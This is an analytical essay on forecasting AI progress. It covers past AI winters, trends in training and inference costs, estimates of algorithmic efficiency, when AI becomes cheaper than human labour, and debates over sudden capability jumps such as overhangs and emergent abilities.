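During the AI winters, funding, enthusiasm and the number of AI firms fell. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Computing power kept growing throughout, and so did some technical work. Patent counts overstate the growth in technical work because the patent office also changed its rules on algorithms.

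Nobody kept a general index of AI capability in those decades, so progress has to be judged from particular skills. Speech recognition has the clearest record. In the late 1970s, an IBM program with a 1,000-word vocabulary needed about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. In 1987, a Carnegie Mellon system recognized 1,000 words from any speaker with 95% accuracy, but took ten times as long as the speech itself. By 1997, a home computer could take dictation of continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Test conditions differed, so these figures can't give an exact rate of progress. Still, vocabulary grew about 23-fold between 1987 and 1997, the decade when AI was least fashionable.

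These gains came from replacing handwritten rules about language with statistics learned from large collections of text. IBM's speech group did not describe its work as AI, and companies renamed rule-based programs "business logic", so part of the measured slump was a change of label.

Neural networks also advanced. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no such attempt had had any success. Three years later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. By 1996 a network from Bell Labs was reading handwritten digits in commercial cheque-processing machines.

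Capability did stall in expert systems, where most of the 1980s money had gone. They did not develop into general reasoners, and DARPA never got the general-purpose tool for building them that it had ordered from two start-ups. But there is little evidence that AI had been advancing rapidly towards human ability and then stopped. Investors had mistaken success in narrow domains for progress towards broad competence, and funding fell abruptly when they recognised the mistake. A forecaster who used funding to measure capability would have concluded that capability had surged and then crashed, even though speech recognition and neural networks were improving throughout.

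The same warning applies to pessimists. The textbook's verdict on neural networks was based on extrapolating from past failure, just as Simon had extrapolated from early success. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a later example from outside AI. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to settle at about 72%, but by 2025 the American figure was around 92% and still rising.

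### The base rate of winters

AI became a named field in 1956 and has had two winters in the 70 years since. Dividing two by 70 gives a chance of about 3% that a winter begins in any given year, or about 25% over a decade.

That figure depends heavily on how one counts. If Haigh is right that the 1970s don't qualify as a winter, one onset in 70 years gives 1.4% a year and 13% over a decade. If both onsets count, leaving out the roughly 19 years of winter, when a new one couldn't begin, raises the estimate to about 4% a year. Counting the end of machine translation funding in 1966 as a separate winter would raise it further.

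Even with an agreed count, two AI winters are too few to estimate how often winters occur with any precision. If winters begin at random with a constant yearly chance, two onsets in 70 years give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 0.3% to 10%. The chance of at least one winter starting in a given decade could then be anywhere from 3% to roughly 65%.

A constant yearly chance of a winter is doubtful, since winters follow booms. An alternative is to count booms instead of years. Both completed AI booms ended in a winter. Laplace's rule, a standard correction for tiny samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a 75% chance that the present boom will eventually end in a winter too. It's unclear from the record whether 3% a year or 75% per boom is the better starting point. The lengths of past booms don't help predict when the present one might end,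 either. The first lasted about 18 years and the second about seven, and the present one has lasted about 14 if it began with the deep-learning successes of 2012.

The two winters also differ from each other and from the present. In the first, most of the funding came from governments, and wartime politics contributed to the cuts. The second involved both a defence programme and a commercial market for a single kind of product. The base rate is best treated as a reason not to put the chance of another winter near zero.

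### Could the present boom end the same way?

One argument for another AI winter is financial. AI companies are building data centres ahead of demand, and much of the funding comes from investors who expect revenue to keep growing very fast. Suppose companies quadruple their computing capacity every year because they expect revenue to quadruple, but revenue only doubles. After two years they have 16 times the capacity and four times the revenue, so each unit of capacity brings in a quarter as much revenue as before. Investors could then withdraw even though AI was useful and improving.

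Earlier booms also show why expectations are hard to lower gradually. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that AI researchers who had promised DARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Companies that must justify a high valuation face a similar pressure. Shortages of electricity and chips could delay the growth that investors have paid for. Cheaper computers that did the same job ruined the makers of Lisp machines, and today's expensive chips could also lose their value quickly.

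The main reply is that AI now has many paying customers. In 1988 DARPA alone supplied about two-thirds of federal AI funding, so one sceptical official could do great damage. According to Epoch AI's data, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would be around $80 billion by the end of 2026. This revenue makes a collapse in interest on the scale of the 1990s much less likely. A crash is still possible if revenue doesn't cover what companies have spent and borrowed. The growth rate also can't last, because it would take AI revenue to about $100 trillion by the end of 2031, close to the output of the world economy.

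A second reply is that AI has begun to help build its successors, so progress depends less on hiring more researchers. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s during the previous boom, shows why this argument needs evidence. It is a vast collection of common-sense facts and rules. Lenat estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Cyc now has some 30 million rules but has never reached that stage. The argument is stronger today because AI already does useful research work, according to staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. But AI systems that do research need computers to run on, so a financial crash would restrict them too.

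A crash and a technical plateau would affect capability differently. In a crash, companies stop buying chips, but the chips they own keep working and methods can still improve. Suppose a company's effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year, and better methods alone would triple it. If the company stops adding chips, its effective compute still triples each year, which is about 44% of the earlier pace measured in doublings. The true figure would probably be lower, because developing better methods takes experiments, which need computing power.

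In a technical plateau, capability stops improving even though companies keep adding computing power. More money would then do little until someone found a new approach, as happened with expert systems. A plateau is likely to cause a crash once investors notice it, but a crash can happen without a plateau, as it did for speech recognition in the 1970s.

The order of events should help distinguish a crash-driven slowdown from a plateau. In a crash, chip orders fall before capability growth slows, whereas in a plateau, capability flattens while spending is still rising. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, about five months ahead of trend, is evidence that no general plateau had begun by then. It is much weaker evidence against a coming crash, since Lisp machines and expert systems were still attracting money shortly before their markets collapsed.

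## What do the costs of training and running AI predict?

The cost of producing the best AI model rises every year, while the cost of matching last year's best model falls. A forecaster who looks at only one of these trends may conclude that progress will soon become unaffordable, or that powerful AI will soon be almost free.

| Measure | Change per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that goes into the largest training runs | up 5-fold | since 2020 |
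| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | up 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | up 3- to 18-fold | 2024–2025 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | down 13-fold | since 2023 |

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give an example of how the best available score can become more expensive even as every older score becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of running a model falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing. The best available score then costs ten times as much as before.

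### The rising cost of the best models

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. As of mid-2026, the largest training run it knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computing also gets about 30% cheaper each year, according to an Epoch figure that Gundlach and colleagues use, so using five times as much each year multiplies the cost by about 3.5. At that rate, a developer whose largest run cost $100 million would have to spend about $4.3 billion on a run three years later to keep up with the trend.

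Company spending has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spending covers experiments and running models for customers as well as training.

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT, it grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation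 of chips.

The nine-month figure is for new chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of all AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. In the most recent year it has measured, the total grew 2.6-fold.

Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of that capacity nearly doubles every year. If the largest run used 1% of capacity today, its successor in about seven years would need all of it, and developers would run short well before then because they also need chips for experiments and customers. Epoch AI argues that companies would have to build computing capacity faster for scaling to continue, although capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The trend in computing therefore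 gives more reason to expect a slowdown than a sudden acceleration, unless better methods compensate for slower growth in computing.

### The falling price of a given result

Epoch's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall in price comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that Epoch worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates and found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

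In that example the price fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Prices tend to fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. A forecast for a particular task should therefore account for how long AI has been able to do it. The rate also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold in mathematics.

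Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a benchmark, adjusted for score, fell more slowly between April 2024 and November 2025, by five- to tenfold a year. They estimated this from models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), 11.7-fold for competition mathematics, and 4.7-fold for a set of real programming tasks. The programming estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall in price.

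Prices reflect competition as well as technology. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers can't charge much more than the hardware costs. The price of achieving a given score in competition mathematics fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but only 4.7-fold among open ones. The difference, a factor of 2.5, is a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking profit margins. Cheaper hardware explains another factor of 1.4, leaving about 3.3 for better methods. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may also be paying for part of the fall.

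*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest recent estimate. Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, comparing the list prices of all models on sale after adjusting for capability. The index fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). A 40% fall is a 1.7-fold improvement, compared with Epoch's 13-fold.

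Much of this gap probably arises because the two estimates track different prices. Epoch follows the lowest price of reaching a given score, while Zhu follows the whole market's price per token, the word fragment by which companies charge for AI. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than Epoch's figure would suggest. Zhu's result, like claims of acceleration, also depends on how far apart the capability scale places models. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated rate of decline by about half under two of three statistical treatments.

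### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Forecasters try to measure the contribution of better methods separately, partly because models of AI research that speeds itself up depend on it.

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow:

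L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger than they are, by factors that grow exponentially with time. They fitted the growth rates to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In the best fit, the computing needed to reach a given error fell by half in 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The data were also compatible with any halving time between 4.5 and 14.3 months, at 95% confidence.

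This formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing for small models as for large ones. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β could vary, and these predicted the data almost as well. The published record therefore wasn't enough to tell whether the assumption was right.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption with experiments. They took a small modern model, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Even after the team added published estimates for improvements it hadn't tested, the total was less than a factor of 100. Ho and colleagues'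 estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Scale explained most of the discrepancy. The team trained LSTM and transformer models of different sizes. The LSTM, a standard design before 2017, reads text one step at a time. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, processes a whole passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which takes larger training runs.

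Extended to 2023 training budgets, this trend implies that the transformer gives a saving of about 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, multiplies that by 3.7, and improvements that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total saving is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

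The main weakness of this result is how far it extrapolates. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training budget was more than a million times the smallest budget in the fit. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data and everything since 2023, including reasoning models.

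If efficiency gains from new methods depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used as a baseline. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that activates only part of itself for each token, and uses more computing every year without inventing anything new. The model's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

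Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared four estimates of algorithmic efficiency:

| Estimate | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7-fold |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold |

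On the logarithmic scale that growth models use, the highest of these rates is 13 times the lowest. The lowest leaves out the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, so it is too pessimistic if researchers find another idea as important. Ho and colleagues probably credit better methods with gains that depended on growing budgets, so their rate is too optimistic if budgets stop growing. The highest rate is the most relevant to the cost of running AI, but it comes from 35 data points for the best open models. The same calculation for all open models shows a slight decline in efficiency.

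If some methods improve results mainly in larger training runs, a financial crash that stopped companies from adding chips would also reduce the gains from better methods.

### When AI becomes cheaper than a person

A smooth fall in costs can have an abrupt effect when AI becomes cheaper than human labour. Suppose a task costs $300 for a person to do and $10,000 for an AI. If the AI's cost falls steadily by a factor of 13 each year, the two costs become equal after log(10,000/300) / log(13) = 1.37 years, or about 16 months.

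| Months from now | Cost by AI | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $300 |
| 6 | $2,770 | $300 |
| 12 | $770 | $300 |
| 18 | $213 | $300 |
| 24 | $59 | $300 |

In the first year, AI's cost falls by more than 90%, but employers still have no financial reason to use it. By the end of the second year, it costs a fifth as much as a person. Someone tracking only whether people or AI did the work would see no change for more than a year and then a sudden switch.

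The crossing date depends heavily on how fast costs are assumed to fall. If they fall fivefold a year, the crossing comes after 26 months. If they fall 40% a year, Zhu's rate, it comes after almost seven years. The date also depends on how long AI has been able to do the task. If AI has only just learned to do it, and the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the crossing comes in just under a year. If AI has already been able to do it for two years, the crossing is at least 27 months away.

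Across a whole economy, the switch should be more gradual because the cost of AI relative to people varies between tasks. Suppose AI now costs between 1 and 1,000 times as much as a person, with tasks spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of AI fell 13-fold each year, AI would become cheaper than people at a steady rate across these tasks over 2.7 years. A sudden economy-wide effect would require many tasks to have similar cost ratios, or some other change that affected them all at once. Firms also take time to reorganise work, which would smooth the effect further.

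#### Reliability and long tasks

The simple calculation assumes that AI does the task correctly every time. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and expected that price to fall much more slowly. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time and checking each attempt costs $60. Each success takes two attempts on average, so AI has to cost less than $90 an attempt to compete with a worker paid $300 for the task. AI then becomes cheaper than the worker after 22 months instead of 16.

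If AI succeeds half the time and checking costs $150 an attempt, the two checks needed on average for each success cost $300. That is as much as the worker costs, so AI can't become cheaper until its reliability improves, however far its price falls. At a 60% success rate, AI would be cheaper than the worker at any price under $30 an attempt. If it already cost only a few dollars, this modest gain in reliability would be enough to make employers switch. Falling prices can therefore make it possible for a small gain in reliability to have a sudden effect.

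Unreliability is more expensive on longer tasks. Tadepalli describes a simple model in which an AI has a constant chance of failing for each unit of time the work would take a person. An AI that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person two hours would succeed at only one in 16 of those that take eight. If each attempt at the longer task also costs four times as much, each success costs 32 times as much. If costs fell 13-fold a year, it would take another 16 months for a success on the longer task to become as cheap as one on the shorter task had been. An agent that corrects its own mistakes along the way would do better than the model predicts.

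#### Heavier use of computing

The 13-fold figure also applies only to results that AI can already achieve. For the hardest tasks, users may need the newest model and a lot of computing. Gundlach and colleagues' price study found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run o3 on the puzzles of ARC-AGI. Higher spending also explains part of the improvement in scores. When the researchers held the cost of the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, although the effect was much smaller in mathematics and programming.

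Zhu tried to measure the price of completed tasks directly and couldn't establish that it had fallen. This doesn't refute Epoch's estimate, because Zhu had measurements of token use from only one point in time and for only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their performance in Epoch's data. But the price of a completed task is the most useful price for predicting when AI will replace human labour, and it remains poorly measured. Total spending on AI also may not fall when prices do. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

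### Could costs reveal a jump in advance?

Cost trends are most useful for predicting jumps that a company might make by spending more. With training runs growing fivefold a year, a run ten times larger than the trend would put its developer about 17 months ahead, and a run a hundred times larger would put it just under three years ahead. Each further 17 months therefore costs ten times as much as the last. A hundred times Anthropic's current spending on computing would be about $4 trillion a year, several times what the whole industry invests. A ten-year jump through spending alone is very unlikely at current budgets.

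Costs are less informative about jumps from new methods. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, at 2017 training budgets, a transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. At the average rate of 2.7-fold a year estimated by Ho and colleagues, methods would take more than four years to improve that much. But computing budgets were also growing about fourfold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, was growing about 11-fold a year. The transformer's gain equaled less than two years of that growth.

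A smooth efficiency trend is only weak evidence that progress in methods is smooth. Ho and colleagues' main formula assumes steady exponential improvement, whereas Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture. Such changes are harder to anticipate when a method's advantage grows with computing power, because the method may look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than what it would replace. Researchers might discover its value only after paying for a large run.

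Prices can also change suddenly without a sudden change in the capability of the best models. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, because cheap new models went on sale in those months. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the best models kept improving.

A new capability has no price history. Epoch could start tracking the cost of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond only once a model had reached that score. If a future model suddenly gained an important ability, its price record would begin on the day of the jump, just as aeroplanes entered the record of transatlantic speeds only once they could cross the ocean. The price might then fall along an ordinary curve.

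## Could capability jump without AI improving itself?

Costs give little warning of a jump in capability, so forecasters who expect one have to argue from how intelligence works. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated the claim that AGI will emerge suddenly from the claim that its arrival will have explosive effects, which people had tended to treat as one claim. A sudden arrival would not require AI that improves AI, though explosive effects might.

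AI Impacts published a review of the arguments for expecting a jump in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020, before nearly all of today's language models existed. The organization judged most of the arguments weak, but usually listed what would change that assessment.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Fairly small evolutionary changes to an ape's brain produced a species that landed on the Moon. If similarly small changes to an AI system's design could make a similar difference, its capability might jump.

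*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most detailed version of this argument. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex but much the same anatomy. Yudkowsky thinks better "algorithms" explain most of the difference in ability. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, humans would have evolved much sooner.

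Complex adaptations also had little time to evolve, since only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from chimpanzees. A gene that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, that is 875 generations, and a second gene that is useful only alongside the first can't spread much until the first is common.

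Yudkowsky adds that improvement didn't become harder as human intelligence evolved. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had soon stopped helping, a more efficient brain would have shrunk to save energy, but the brains of human ancestors grew. In the fossil record, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. Yudkowsky would therefore be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the human level.

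Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that chimpanzees are bad at science and engineering because evolution never selected them for it. AI developers select for usefulness at every stage, so usefulness should grow more steadily. AI Impacts similarly argues that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it isn't clear humans are disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids were. A process that had selected for human-like success could probably have produced a somewhat worse human with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

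Much of the human advantage may also come from groups rather than individual brains, because language lets people build on what others have learned. Yudkowsky accepts that this complicates the comparison, since humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. He also accepts that selection for intelligence probably intensified among human ancestors. If so, the large gain in ability came partly from a large amount of optimisation. The decisive change is also hard to identify. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that a trait peculiar to modern humans need not have caused their success, just as the loyalty of modern chihuahuas doesn't show that their ancestors were unusually loyal.

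However, the reply from selection has a gap. If evolution produced a change with very general benefits while selecting for something else, then such changes exist, and AI developers could also find one by accident. A commenter in the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* considers it obvious that simple changes made apes much better at accumulating culture, and asks whether human designers would miss changes like these. If developers constantly look for them, they should find them early, while AI is still weak and the effect is modest. If they find one late, in a system that is already strong in other respects, the effect could be much larger.

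The debate over this question has changed people's views less than one might expect. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply at length but reports only a small update towards very fast takeoff. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The human case is a single example, so it shows that small changes can have enormous consequences, but not how often they do.

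### One missing insight

Capability could jump without AI improving itself if intelligence is simple and researchers lack only one idea, since that last discovery could turn a mediocre system into a very capable one. AI Impacts gives some reasons people believe intelligence is simple: evolution found it relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all that many other intellectual tasks require. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps have still been rare.

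Christiano objects that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, and expects that system to transform the economy already. This argument assumes that the worse version would be nearly as useful, which people who expect a jump can deny while accepting that it comes first. Early aeroplanes, for example, got faster for years without being any use for crossing the Atlantic.

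AI Impacts argues on economic grounds that we should expect valuable precursors. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second, and today's bullets travel at 100. Manufacturers will pay almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun, so they will build it early, while it is still very expensive. Bullet speed jumps, but value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they jumped in explosive power by weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The argument assumes that investors know where the threshold is. Gunmakers might, but nobody knows which ability would make AI a hundred times more useful, so investors can't smooth out the jump by paying for that ability early.

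The same review covers several related arguments:

| Reason to expect a jump | Reply from AI Impacts |
|---|---|
| AI becomes far more valuable once it is slightly better than people | People differ in skill, and AI overtakes them at different times on different tasks |
| An AI that can do a whole job will already be superhuman at parts of it | People can use AI for those parts first, as drivers do with navigation |
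| The first AGI may start at a high level, as the first plane was already 40 feet wide | If the quality matters, people were probably already improving it by other means |
| AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, was itself a jump | One case among many would say little about where to expect another |

AI Impacts acknowledges an exception to the reply about using AI for parts of a job. A human driver who is still steering can't benefit from a computer's reaction speed, so that advantage would arrive only when the computer took over completely. AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a jump, but it does give one modest example from AI, a 2007 jump in computer chess ratings equal to a little over five years of earlier progress.

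More recent evidence suggests that insights contributed less than computing power to the best language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from the computing power used in training, the release date and the developer. Computing power accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The computing power used to train the top models grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

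In the formula, ten times as much computing adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. For a model that scores 20%, the shared improvements in method alone would raise the score to about 33%, and the growth in computing alone would raise it to about 82%.

Individual models varied much more than the shared trend. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile turned computing into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that variation probably reflects specialisation, but better recipes could also matter. The formula also counts some of the gains from methods that work best in large runs, such as the transformer, as gains from computing. The study covers only two and a half years, starting well after the transformer and barely overlapping with reasoning models, so it can't rule out a rare insight. But it does suggest that hidden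 breakthroughs didn't put the leading companies ahead.

### Overhang

An *overhang* is a stock of unused resources, usually computing power, that a new method could exploit all at once. Suppose AI companies own far more chips than they can use profitably for training, because existing methods stop improving beyond a certain scale. Then somebody finds a method that keeps improving. Its developer can scale it up immediately, without waiting for factories to make more chips, and pass through several years' worth of growth in a single training run.

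In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines an incautious group that gets exciting early results and reruns its design with a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The scenario ends in self-improvement, but the increase in computing power doesn't depend on it. The largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, so a 100,000-fold increase equals about seven years of growth.

Heavy, continuous investment makes such a leap harder. If extra computing brings large gains, as AI Impacts points out, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it by the time AI reaches any given level. The share of the world's AI computing that the largest training run already uses sets a ceiling on how much a new method could scale at once:

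| Share used by the largest run | Largest possible increase | Years of growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 2.9 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 0.4 |

At recent growth rates, this share nearly doubles each year, so 1% would become about 7% in three years, and the ceiling would fall from 100-fold to 14-fold. The practical ceiling is even lower because no single company controls all the chips.

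Investment also has an effect in the other direction, because it builds a larger stock of chips that a much better method could take over from other work. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* concludes that, if investment hasn't reached its maximum before takeoff, raising it makes the takeoff significantly faster. In this model, the most important overhang is in software efficiency, meaning software improvements that nobody has yet exploited.

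A pause in training could create an overhang too. If companies stopped enlarging their training runs for three years while the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, the largest run could grow almost 18-fold on the day they resumed, which is nearly two years of growth. Under AI Impacts' method, this catching up wouldn't be a discontinuity, but it would feel abrupt to anyone who had got used to the pause.

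Copying is another possible source of a jump. Training a model takes much more computing than running it. If training occupies 100,000 chips for three months and a finished copy needs ten, the same chips can then run 10,000 copies, which may look like 10,000 skilled workers appearing overnight. AI Impacts thinks this argument rests on a confusion. A new audio player can also spread to millions of computers at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Similarly, if the previous AI model was nearly as good, its copies were already doing nearly as much work. Copying therefore enlarges a jump that something else has caused.

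Unused ability is a subtler kind of overhang. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), language models improved sharply at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. This improvement didn't require a bigger model. Developers later trained the reasoning models of 2024 to work this way.

### Abrupt learning during training

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that, on some tasks, language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved rapidly as they got larger. They called the abilities that appeared this way *emergent*. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the examples.

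A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. If only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets nine out of ten digits right scores the same as one that gets none right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, on the same tasks, the probability a model gives to each correct token follows a smooth curve.

A task with 20 steps shows how this works. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.9^20 = 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year:

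| Year | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

Longer tasks delay the rise in success rate but don't make it sharper. Going from 10% to 90% success takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate, whether the task has 20 steps or 2,000. Employers have several years to notice the change if each halving takes a year, but less than half a year if each takes a month.

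The reply about metrics is therefore good news for forecasters, who can predict the rise by tracking errors per step. It is less reassuring for people affected by the finished task, because a working cyberattack has very different consequences from a half-working one.

#### Luck between training runs

The metric didn't explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that progress stayed abrupt on 8% of the tasks with the sharpest breakthroughs in one large benchmark collection. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck is part of the explanation. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit addition.

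At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As models got larger, the chance of success mostly rose gradually, while the most common score jumped. Someone who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the random seed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so they were not an artifact of the metric. There was also a real threshold in depth, because models with fewer than three layers almost never succeeded.

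For example, suppose the chance that a model learns a skill is 10% in one generation and 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in the next four. A company that trains one model per generation has a 27% chance of first seeing the skill in the second generation, 32% in the third and 22% in the fourth. The chance of learning the skill rises steadily, but nobody can predict which generation will have it first.

The team found a similar split in real language models. They took a model with half a billion parameters, scrambled its final layer, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

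#### Inside the plateau

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change inside the model. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all twenty models in the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

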